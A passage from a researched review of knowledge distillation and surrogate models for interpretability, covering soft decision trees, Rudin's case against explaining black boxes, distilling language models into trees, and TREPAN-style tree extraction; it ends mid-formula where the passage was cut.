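Researchers in explanation adopted the name almost at once. In 2016 Che and colleagues trained boosted trees on the outputs of networks that predict intensive care outcomes, to make the networks interpretable, and presented this as a form of knowledge distillation. Frosst and Hinton put "distilling" in the title of their 2017 paper on soft decision trees. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues approximated networks with sets of curves. They wrote that they were using distillation to explain the teacher, which was "for a different purpose" from the original one.

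The same people worked on both procedures. Rich Caruana co-wrote the 2006 compression paper and the 2018 paper on curves, and Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote the 2015 and 2017 papers. They already had a procedure and a name for it, and in the later papers they changed the student model.

Tan and colleagues also applied the name to older work. They include Craven and Shavlik's 1995 trees among the models into which researchers had "distilled" black boxes, although Craven and Shavlik called their method extraction. Other papers date distillation much later. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* traces it back to model compression. *Rectified Decision Trees* (2020) calls the paper by Hinton and colleagues the first work and describes the use of distillation in interpretability as recent. The term was recent, but researchers had been using the procedure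 for explanation for 25 years. A search for "distillation" alone will miss most of the early research, which is filed under "rule extraction".

### Surveys that mix the two

Ras and colleagues divide explanation methods for deep networks into three families: methods that highlight the important parts of an input, networks that produce explanations along with their predictions, and "model distillation", their term for fitting surrogates. They put LIME in the last family, along with SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs.

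They add that the 2015 paper has a method "with the same name", and they treat it as a specific form of model distillation, although explanation research borrowed the name from that paper. The 2015 method also doesn't fit their definition, because its student was another opaque network. Both purposes appear again in a subclass they call model translation, which covers smaller models that imitate a network over a whole dataset. They write that such a model may be directly explainable or "smaller and easier to deploy".

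Vidal and Ferry go further in their July 2026 survey. In a passage on surrogates, they cite the 2015 paper, together with Frosst and Hinton's, as an example of distillation in which "one trains an interpretable classifier" on the teacher's labels. But Hinton and colleagues did not train an interpretable classifier in the 2015 paper, and their models included a speech recogniser with 85 million parameters.

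The meaning of "model compression" has also changed. In the 2006 paper that introduced the term, it meant training a separate model to imitate an existing one, as in distillation. Vidal and Ferry use it for simplifying the existing model itself, for example by deleting weights from a network or trees from a forest. Many engineers use it in a similar way and warn against confusing it with distillation.

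### Other names for a surrogate

"Global surrogate" is the clearest alternative term because it indicates that the model stands in for another. Some surveys call the approach "explanation by simplification". "Mimic model" is ambiguous because "mimic" has been used for both procedures. Che and colleagues called their approach "interpretable mimic learning", but in 2014 Ba and Caruana had used "mimic" for shallow networks that they trained to imitate deep ones, and the shallow networks are no easier to interpret.

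*DeforestVis* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2023) gives "metamodel" and "emulator" as synonyms for "surrogate". Engineers use all three terms for a fast approximation of a slow computer simulation, such as a model of airflow over a wing. They run the approximation instead of the simulation to save time, and they may not care whether anyone can interpret it. So in an engineering paper, even "surrogate" often means a replacement.

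"Model extraction" has two meanings. Bastani and colleagues used it in 2017 for fitting a decision tree to a black box in order to interpret it. In computer security, it means stealing a model by sending queries to a company's system and training a copy on the answers. Both involve fitting a second model to a black box's outputs, but an auditor wants a model that people can understand, while an attacker wants one that works as well as the original.

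### Papers on distillation and interpretability that do not use surrogates

A paper with both "distillation" and "interpretability" in its title may not involve a surrogate. In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, for example, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked whether ordinary distillation makes the student network itself easier to interpret. They used images in which annotators had marked the pixels belonging to objects, scenes, textures and other concepts. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they compared the regions where the unit responded most strongly with the regions marked for each concept. If the overlap was more than 5% of the two regions' combined area, they counted the unit as a *concept detector*.

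One experiment compared three ways of training the same network on ImageNet, including label smoothing, which mixes equal probabilities for all classes into the true labels.

| Training | Accuracy | Concept detectors | Object detectors | Scene detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 69.94% | 275 | 146 | 41 |
| Label smoothing | 70.13% | 219 | 107 | 45 |
| Distillation | 70.80% | 312 | 155 | 74 |

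Han and colleagues attribute the gain to the information about similar classes in the teacher's soft targets, such as the probability given to other breeds for a picture of a border collie. Label smoothing provides no such information, and it reduced the number of detectors even though it raised accuracy, which supports their explanation. They also emphasise that distillation makes a network concentrate on objects, but the evidence for this is weaker because 33 of the 37 additional detectors are scene detectors. The evidence is stronger for some other forms of distillation. For example, when the teacher had the same architecture as the student, object detectors rose from 146 to 173.

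The benefit also depends on how one measures interpretability. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a 152-layer network into a 34-layer one, using five combinations of temperature and weight on the teacher. They examined which parts of an image contributed to the student's predictions. In all five cases, the fine-grained pattern of these contributions scored worse than that of a student trained without a teacher. Weighting the teacher heavily also reduced accuracy and made the student worse at even roughly locating the relevant region.

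Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, found that a student's explanations may be inconsistent with its teacher's after ordinary distillation. They therefore trained the student to reproduce the teacher's explanations as well as its predictions, and reported gains in accuracy and faithfulness to the teacher. Their "explainable knowledge distillation" still transfers knowledge to a small student model. None of these three studies uses the student to explain the teacher, so they are closer to distillation for compression.

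### Defensive distillation and "distillation attacks"

Security researchers have also used distillation to try to make networks harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to their input. In *defensive distillation*, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in the mid-2010s, a network learns from the soft targets of another network with the same architecture, so the student is no smaller or easier to interpret than its teacher. Carlini and Wagner soon found attacks that got past the defence.

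AI companies use the term "distillation attack" for training a competing system on their models' outputs without permission, not for an attempt to break a defence of this kind. Since 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accused other developers, most of them Chinese, of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts and resold access. The companies they named have denied wrongdoing or have not responded. China's government has called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common practice. The alleged student is another large language model that its developer would use in place of the teacher, so this too is closer to compression than to explanation.

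### Three questions to ask of a paper

Since the names are unreliable, it is safer to look at what the researchers built and what they used it for.

1. *What is the student?* If it is another neural network, the paper is almost certainly not about a surrogate. If it is a short tree, a rule list or a set of curves, it may be.
2. *Which model do people use afterwards?* If the teacher goes on making the decisions, the student is there to explain it. If the student takes over, it is a replacement, even if it is easy to read.
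3. *Do the researchers report fidelity?* A paper that offers a student as an explanation but gives only its accuracy has left out the evidence that the student resembles the teacher.

The answers for four papers are as follows.

| Paper | Student | Model in use afterwards | Fidelity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Additive curves | The teacher | Reported alongside accuracy | Explanation |
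| Han and colleagues | A neural network | The student | Accuracy and concept detectors instead | Compression |
| *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* | A decision tree | The student | The goal is the tree's own performance | Readable replacement |
| Chatzimparmpas and colleagues | A weighted set of one-question trees | Either | Reported | Explanation or replacement |

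The second question matters most for *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022), which uses a teacher to make a decision tree perform better. Once the tree has been trained, the teacher "is no longer needed". The tree makes the bank's decisions itself, so its explanation of them would still be true if it disagreed with the teacher. The first question alone would wrongly suggest a surrogate, because the student is a decision tree.

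*DeforestVis* is harder to classify. This visual tool approximates a complex model with the weighted votes of many one-question trees, and lets users trade fidelity against the number of trees. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues present the trees as a way to interpret the complex model, yet the first goal they list for users is to replace that model with the surrogate. Users can also override individual rules. Correcting a bad rule may improve the trees if an analyst plans to use them for decisions, but if the complex model stays in use, the correction only makes the trees a less faithful description of it.

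## Does the transparent model explain the network or replace it?

A network can help to train a transparent model that then replaces it. The best-known example is the soft decision tree that Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017. They wrote, "At test time, we use the decision tree as our model," though researchers often cite the tree as a way of explaining a network. Frosst and Hinton expected the tree to be slightly less accurate than the network, often much faster, and easy to explain. A reader can see why the tree made a decision, but Frosst and Hinton didn't test whether the tree also shows how the network decides.

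### How a soft decision tree works

An ordinary decision tree sends each input either left or right at every question. A soft tree gives each direction a probability. Inner node $i$ has a *filter* $w_i$, which is a list of weights with one for each number in the input, and a constant $b_i$. The probability of going right is

$$p_i(x)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(x\cdot w_i+b_i)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

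The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and a larger $\beta$ pushes that probability towards 0 or 1. If the input is an image, the filter has one weight per pixel, so people can view it as a picture of where ink makes the right or left branch more likely.

Each leaf $\ell$ has class probabilities $Q^\ell$ that are learned in training and then stay the same for every input. Frosst and Hinton therefore called the leaves "bigots". The input affects only the probability of reaching each leaf. This *path probability* $P^\ell(x)$ is the product of the probabilities of the turns leading to the leaf.

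In a tree with three inner nodes and four leaves, the probability of going right for a certain image might be 0.8 at the top node, 0.3 at the left node below it and 0.9 at the right one.

| Leaf | Turns | Path probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | left, left | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| B | left, right | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| C | right, left | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| D | right, right | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

The tree could average the four leaves' class probabilities, weighted by their path probabilities, or it could use leaf D alone. Frosst and Hinton found averaging marginally more accurate, but it makes every filter in the tree contribute to every prediction. They chose the most probable leaf so that the explanation includes only the filters along one path, which in a tree of depth 8 means 8 filters instead of 255.

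The soft splits make the tree easier to train. Because its probabilities change smoothly with its weights, Frosst and Hinton could fix the size of the tree in advance and adjust all its filters and leaves together by gradient descent, instead of choosing one split at a time. They described the loss as the cross-entropy between each leaf and the target probabilities $T$, weighted by the path probability:

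$$L(x)=-\sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\sum_k T_k\log Q^\ell_k.$$

The formula printed in their paper instead takes the logarithm of the whole double sum. This can't be right, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the sum is never positive and has no real logarithm. The version above follows their description in words. In this version, an input has little influence on a leaf that it is unlikely to reach, so each leaf specialises, mostly fitting the inputs that the filters send to it.

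Early in training, some nodes sent almost every input the same way. The sigmoid is nearly flat there, so the gradient was too small to correct them. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for unbalanced splits. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of the inputs reaching node $i$ that go right, the node's penalty is proportional to

$$-\tfrac12\log\alpha_i-\tfrac12\log(1-\alpha_i),$$

which is 0.69 for an even split and 2.31 for a split of 99 to 1. They halved the strength of the penalty at each level down the tree. A node near the bottom may have only two classes left to separate, and if one is much more common than the other, an even split would be a mistake.

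### A more accurate tree

Frosst and Hinton compared trees trained on the true labels with trees trained with a network's help. They used three tasks: recognising MNIST digits, predicting the result of a Connect 4 game from a board position, and identifying capital letters from numerical measurements of their shapes.

| Task | Depth of tree | Tree alone | Tree with a network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
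| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect 4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letters | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (ensemble) |

The help closed about half the gap between tree and network on the digits but only about a sixth of it on the letters.

These figures show that a network can help to train a better tree, but not that the tree represents the network faithfully. For the digits, Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on targets that combined the network's predictions with the true labels. Like the true-label term in the 2015 loss, these labels pull the tree towards the right answer even where the network is wrong. Frosst and Hinton also didn't report the tree's fidelity to the network.

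The accuracies do limit the fidelity, assuming the tree and network were tested on the same data. On MNIST, both must be right on at least 95.97% of the images and must disagree on at least 2.45%, so the fidelity lies between 95.97% and 97.55%. Most of this agreement comes from images that both classified correctly. The network misclassified about 79 of the 10,000 test images, and the tree may have repeated all of those errors or none. On the letters, the fidelity can't exceed 85.1%, so the tree disagreed with the ensemble on at least one letter in seven.

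The tree may also be harder to read than its short paths imply. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the eight filters on one path contain 6,272 weights. Frosst and Hinton illustrated their method with a tree of depth 4, in which one filter separates 3s from 8s by detecting ink in the two places that would close up a 3. Their accuracy figures come from the deeper tree, whose filters they did not show.

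### When a better student counts as an explanation

Some researchers count an improvement in the student as interpretability in itself. Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2018), in *TIP*, call a procedure *δ-interpretable* if it reduces a simple model's expected error to at most $\delta$ times its previous value without changing the type of model. On MNIST, using the network to train the tree cut the tree's error from 5.55% to 3.24%, a $\delta$ of about 0.58.

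For Dhurandhar and colleagues, the simple model can also be a person. In one of their examples, a semiconductor engineer used a rule list to improve a manufacturing process. They argue that the only general way to tell whether people have understood something is to see whether they do better at a relevant task. This is a reasonable test of whether information is useful, but not of whether a tree describes a network. A tree could perform better by diverging from the network, and the definition doesn't require a network.

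Some methods for improving students deliberately train them to differ from the teacher. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* describes one called Probability Shift. When the teacher ranks a wrong class first, the method swaps that class's probability with the true class's before training the student. This helps if the student will replace the teacher, but, like mixing in true labels, it makes the student a less faithful explanation of the teacher.

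A student can even outperform its teacher while giving a misleading picture of it. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to run a simulated grid with 14 substations. The network could relieve overloaded lines by choosing among 219 ways of switching the connections. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to the network's choices in states where at least one line was above 85% of its limit. In 100 test episodes, each lasting up to three simulated weeks, the network kept the grid running to the end 37 times, the tree 59 times, and taking no action 3 times.

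But the tree chose the network's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states. The network depended most on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree depended most on how equipment was connected within the substations. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree did better partly because the network was not fully trained and sometimes chose a worse action at random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. A grid operator might reasonably prefer the tree, but an engineer who read it to learn why the network switches connections would be misled.

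### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Part of the argument is that a surrogate that always agreed with the black box could replace it, while one that sometimes disagrees misdescribes it on those inputs. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that matches the original model 90% of the time. A user who can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong has no good reason to trust either model.

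The dilemma would matter less if transparent models were much less accurate, because people would then have a strong reason to keep the black box. Rudin calls the belief in a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something to people. One example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for

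- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and the short list had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. The short list is also easier to use correctly, because if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team instead submitted a transparent additive model and won a prize, and Rudin reports that the transparent models performed as well as the black boxes. Rudin argues that similar results may be possible elsewhere because a finite dataset often allows many different models with nearly the best possible accuracy. Statisticians call these models the *Rashomon set*,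 and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a conjecture that may not hold for a particular problem, and Rudin acknowledges that finding the simple model can take hard computation and expert knowledge.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the dilemma and adds that explanations "give authority to black box models" when people could look for models they can understand. This criticism doesn't apply to a tree that replaces its teacher. Rudin accepts that opaque models can be useful during development, for example to find out how accurate a model can be. Frosst and Hinton's use of a network fits this view, although their tree made about four times as many errors on MNIST as the network.

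A replacement still has to be readable. *No silver bullet* points out that there is no rigorous definition of an interpretable model and argues that even models such as decision trees need explaining. The power-grid tree, for instance, is 18 levels deep, so an operator may have to check 18 conditions to follow one decision.

### Reasons to explain the network anyway

People who want an explanation often have no power to replace the model. COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is a trade secret. Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if its owner published it. A researcher who built a perfect surrogate for COMPAS still could not make the courts adopt it. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should prohibit deploying a black box when an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce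 black boxes to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. Where no such rule applies, outsiders have to examine the models in use.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an approximate explanation can help doctors predict how an opaque system's output will change, decide when to overrule it and justify their decisions. They note that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They also cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. But highlighting isn't a surrogate, and they cite other studies in which explanations increased over-reliance or made people and AI perform worse together. Their evidence shows that an imperfect explanation can help, but it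 doesn't show that a surrogate usually will.

In other cases, the network may perform better. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that transparent models can't adequately handle many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin, who has worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, replies that no high-stakes application in that work has yet needed a black box. The two sides are partly talking about different data, since Rudin's strongest examples are tables with meaningful columns. For images, Rudin recommends networks designed to compare parts of a picture with typical examples, and reports that they are about as accurate as ordinary ones. The 15-point gap between tree and ensemble on letters is evidence only about soft trees, and another kind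 of transparent model might do better.

Finally, people may want to study the network itself. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a network that detected malicious software very well. Researchers later found that it relied mainly on the grammar of the comments in the code, which malware authors tend to write badly or leave out. A separate transparent classifier might not have revealed this, because it might have relied on something else. A surrogate that matched the network perfectly could replace it for detecting malware, but it would still have shown how the network behaves.

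These replies don't answer the other half of the dilemma, which is that an imperfect surrogate misdescribes the network somewhere. Anyone who can query the network can at least compare the two outputs for the case at hand and set the surrogate aside if they differ. But this comparison can't show whether a surrogate that gives the same output does so for the same reasons. The power-grid tree, for example, agreed with the network in most states even though it relied on different information.

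### Trees that take over from language models

A large language model can take seconds to make a decision, and each call costs money, which is a practical reason to hand routine decisions to a decision tree. Several groups did this in 2026.

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) worked with a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes got stuck behind obstacles. Every two seconds, a supervisor received a report on the robot and decided whether to plan a new route, wait, call a person or do nothing. At first the language model GPT-6 Luna made these decisions, and each answer became a rule in a decision tree. Once the model had confirmed a rule in two separate episodes, the tree applied it without calling the model. Over 200 warehouse layouts, calls to the model fell from 1.8 per episode in the first 25 to 0.1 in the last 25.

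Ceder and colleagues ran the finished tree without the language model, and it handled an average of 18.3 of 20 new layouts correctly. The language model averaged 16.3 when it made every decision, and rules written by hand averaged 18. On another 100 layouts, the tree averaged 94.7 and the handwritten rules 95. The tree performed about as well as the handwritten rules without copying them, although people had defined the contents of the report, the thresholds and the possible actions. Speed may explain part of the tree's lead over the language model. The tree answered in about 6 microseconds, while the language model took about 1.5 seconds, long enough for the robot's situation to change.

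The tree also differed from its teacher by design. After each episode, Ceder and colleagues reran the simulation without each of the supervisor's interventions to see whether it was needed. The tree had learned from the language model to wait whenever a pedestrian was in the way. In all three training runs, the reruns showed that this rule mostly wasted time, and the system retired it after six episodes. In another experiment, the language model tended to give the same answer when a layout was repeated.

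In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the whole tree before it is used to play Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. One part of the tree predicts what the partner will do, and the other chooses an action in response. The language model revises the tree after practice games, and the system keeps each revision only if the score is at least as good. Compared with the average of two methods that consult a language model during play, the tree needed 77.7% fewer queries and cut the delay per decision by 97.1%. Its reward was 35.4% above the average of all eight competing methods, but some of those were weak. Its average reward was about 6% higher than that of the better of the two methods that use a language model during play.

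A tree can also draw on a language model's general knowledge without imitating its decisions. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the names and types of the columns in a table and asked it for simple rules, such as a threshold on age. They used a few labelled examples to arrange the rules into a tree three or four levels deep, then let the model correct leaves it confidently judged wrong. With two examples per class, the trees averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight datasets, compared with 70.1% for the next best method. The main results compare the trees with the true labels, not with the language model's answers. There is little reason to treat the tree as a surrogate for the model, since the model never classified individual rows to produce training targets.

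The most practical test took place at a logistics company, where auditors decide whether to approve appeals over responsibility for damaged parcels. For *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded two experts at work and had a language model draft rules from the records. Over 22 days, a person refined the rules by studying where they disagreed with human reviewers' decisions, and the team turned them into 1,193 lines of ordinary code. The code replaced a system in which a language model made every decision. That system was right in 72.7% of cases in the first set below, which is worse than approving every appeal. The team also tested a version of the code that passed unresolved cases to Claude Opus 4.6.

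| Cases | Approve everything | Rules alone | Rules plus language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to refine the rules | 74.6% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| 1,462 held out | 76.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| 894 from a recent week | 74.6% | 76.8% | 72.5% |

Adding the language model made the results worse because it rejected too many appeals. On the held-out cases, wrongful rejections rose from 59 to 140. The rules beat approving every appeal by only 0.7 points on those cases, although they did correctly reject some appeals, which approving everything cannot do. On a separate set of 139 cases, the code scored lower than Claude Opus without the rules, 74.1% to 82.7%.

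## How is a decision tree extracted from a trained network?

The simplest way to extract a tree is to run an ordinary tree-learning program on the network's training inputs, with the network's predictions in place of the true labels. But each split divides the remaining examples, so the program has to choose the lower splits based on very little data. In 1995 Craven and Shavlik addressed this problem with TREPAN, which generates new inputs when too few examples remain to choose a split and has the network label them. Much of the later work concerns how to generate those inputs and how many are enough.

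### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN first runs the network on the training examples and replaces their labels with the network's predictions. It also uses the network as an *oracle*, submitting any input it chooses and getting a class back. The tree begins as a single leaf. TREPAN repeatedly picks a leaf, chooses a question for it and adds a new leaf for each answer.

To choose a good question for a leaf, TREPAN needs many inputs that reach it. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets describes 303 heart patients, about 273 of whom were available for training at a time. After three even splits, only about 34 of them would reach each node. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 inputs before each split, so it would generate about 966 more.

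Every generated input must satisfy the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to the node. If the path is "over 60" and "has chest pain", TREPAN draws an age over 60, sets chest pain to "yes" and draws every other feature at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. It uses the observed frequencies for features with a few possible values and a smoothed distribution of the observed values for continuous features.

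TREPAN builds its tree from *m-of-n* tests, which are true when at least $m$ of $n$ conditions hold, such as "at least two of missed payments, high debt and short employment history". A tree that tests one feature at a time needs five tests to express this. TREPAN starts from the single condition that best separates the network's classes and then tries adding others, either keeping $m$ the same or raising it by one. From "missed payments" it could move to "missed payments or high debt" or to "missed payments and high debt". It never uses a feature in two *m-of-n* tests on the same path, because finding inputs that satisfy several overlapping tests can be a hard search problem.

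Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the leaf with the highest score on

$$\text{reach}(N)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(N)\big),$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at node $N$, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9 scores 0.04, while one with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5 scores 0.05. TREPAN therefore expands the second node first, although only a quarter as many inputs reach it. The score is the share of all inputs that the tree currently gets wrong at that node, so it is also the most that expanding the node could add to the tree's overall fidelity.

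A node stays a leaf if the network almost always gives the same class there. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs at the node belong to one class. Craven later derived how many inputs this takes when the network has put every one so far in the same class:

$$n=\frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}=\frac{1.645^2\times 0.95}{0.05}\approx 51.4,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated share of other classes and $z$ depends on the confidence level. So 52 unanimous answers are enough.

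The last control is a limit on the number of questions, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15. TREPAN adds one question at a time, so it produces a series of increasingly large trees. The version in Craven's thesis selects the tree with the highest fidelity on held-out data. It then merges any branches whose leaves all predict the same class, which shortens the tree without changing its predictions.

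### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with two programs that learn trees from the true labels: C4.5, which tests one feature at a time, and ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n tests. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, recognise promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), recognise DNA that codes for proteins, and predict US Congress members' parties from their votes.

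| Measure | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the other trees on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. The same lead should not be expected on every problem. Craven explained in his thesis, which reuses these tasks, that he chose problems on which networks predict better than ordinary trees, because there is little reason to extract a tree otherwise. Fidelity varied more than accuracy, and on the promoter task the tree disagreed with the network on one sequence in seven.

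Craven and Shavlik used the size of a tree as a stand-in for how easy it is to understand. They counted both its questions and its conditions, since an m-of-n question contains several conditions. The next table gives the average number of questions, with the average number of conditions in brackets.

| Data set | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 17.5 (17.5) | 15.7 (48.8) | 11.8 (20.8) |
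| Promoters | 11.2 (11.2) | 12.6 (47.5) | 9.2 (23.8) |
| Protein coding | 155.0 (155.0) | 66.0 (455.3) | 10.0 (36.0) |
| Voting | 20.1 (20.1) | 19.2 (77.3) | 11.2 (20.8) |

TREPAN's trees always had the fewest questions, but they had far fewer conditions than C4.5's trees only on the protein-coding data, and they had about twice as many on the promoter data. The networks were very small by present standards, with at most 40 hidden units in one layer.

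Craven's thesis also applies TREPAN to two networks that other researchers had trained without planning to extract trees from them. One controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The extracted tree had four questions, with 14 conditions in total, and chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of states under three traffic patterns, although it was built using data from only one of them. Most disagreements occurred in states where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. The other network forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with five questions agreed with it on only about 80% of days, but trading on the tree's forecasts gave nearly the same profits and losses over time as trading on the network's. The network's forecasts were often close to zero, so a small difference could reverse the predicted direction.

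### What generated inputs add and what they cost

Craven tested which parts of TREPAN mattered by removing them one at a time and measuring fidelity on six tasks. Without generated inputs, fidelity was clearly lower for heart disease, promoters and the pronunciation of English words. For the first two, larger trees often matched the network less well than smaller ones, as one would expect if the questions lower in the tree were fitted to only a few examples. Generated inputs made little difference for voting or for protein coding, which already had 20,000 examples.

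On the sixth task, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the trees were considerably better without generated inputs. Craven attributes this to TREPAN drawing each feature separately, even though many features of a telephone line depend on one another.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are men and 5% of all patients are pregnant. If a program draws sex and pregnancy separately, half of the pregnant patients it generates will be men. The network will still classify them, and the tree may use some of its few questions to match those classifications. TREPAN's partial remedy is to re-estimate the distributions from the training examples that reach a node. Below a question about sex, it would find no pregnancies among the men and stop generating pregnant men. But the remedy works only if the tree has split on the right feature, and in Craven's tests it made almost no difference.

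Craven also tried drawing inputs uniformly from the whole range of possible values, ignoring the training data. This lowered fidelity on three of the six tasks, most sharply on the telephone data. So separate distributions are a crude model of real inputs, but they are often much better than uniform sampling.

### Sampling from clusters

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) modelled the inputs with a mixture of Gaussians, which preserves some of the relations between features. The mixture treats the data as overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. To generate an input, the method picks a cluster and then draws the features from it.

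The conditions on the path to a node change how often the method picks each cluster. Suppose there are two equally common clusters of patients, one with an average age of 30 and the other of 60, both with a standard deviation of 10 years. At a node for patients over 50, only 2.3% of the younger cluster qualifies, against 84.1% of the older one. The method therefore takes 97% of its inputs for that node from the older cluster, with blood pressure and cholesterol typical of older patients. TREPAN without its local estimates would have drawn those two features from the whole population. But the features are still independent within each cluster, so impossible combinations can occur. Bastani and colleagues suggested more expressive models of the inputs for future work.

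Breiman and Shang's 1996 method, *born-again trees*, draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches it, getting a thousand usable inputs takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing only inputs that satisfy the path's conditions, as TREPAN does, but they did not compare their method with TREPAN.

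On all 12 problems in one comparison, their trees matched the black box more closely than trees from CART, a standard tree-learning program. The margins were usually modest. For neural networks that classified breast cancer, skin disease and prostate cancer, the fidelity scores were 0.956, 0.997 and 0.842, against 0.949, 0.964 and 0.820 for CART. (These are F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses into one number with a maximum of 1.)

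They also tested whether people could use the trees. They gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning a tree with 31 nodes and a shorter rule list, both extracted from a random forest that predicted the risk of diabetes. The students answered questions about the tree more accurately than questions about the list. One question required them to work out which parts of the model applied to patients on arthritis medication, and 91% got it right with the tree but only 65% with the rule list. To know whether a rule in a list applies, a reader has to check that none of the earlier ones did.

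The diabetes tree also helped uncover a fault in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree put those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, at low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice that lowered their risk. Bastani and colleagues checked that the forest itself had the same pattern. A clinic that relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from people who needed it.

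They proved that, as the number of generated inputs grows, the extracted tree converges to the one that greedy splitting would build with unlimited data. Greedy splitting chooses the best question at each node without looking ahead, so it does not always produce the best tree of its size. Suppose a network approves a loan when exactly one of two conditions holds, and each condition holds for half of the applicants, independently of the other. Asking about either condition alone does nothing to separate approvals from refusals. A greedy program that stops when no question helps will therefore return a single leaf, which matches the network half the time, although a tree with three questions would match it perfectly.

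### Two samples can give different trees

Because the inputs are random, running the same method twice on the same network can produce different trees. When two questions separate the classes almost equally well at a node, chance determines which one is chosen, and that choice may change every question below it. For the diabetes forest, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees and counted how often two of them had the same question and threshold in the same place.

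| Inputs generated per split | Born-again trees | Bastani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 22% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 67% |

Even with 20,000 inputs per split, a third of the questions differed between two trees extracted from the same forest.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how many inputs it takes to settle each split. Their method compares the leading question at a node with its rivals on Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the classes are after a split. From the size and variability of the difference, it estimates the probability $p$ that a fresh sample would favour the rival. If $p$ is above a chosen limit $\alpha$, the sample has to grow from $n$ to about

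$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2,$$

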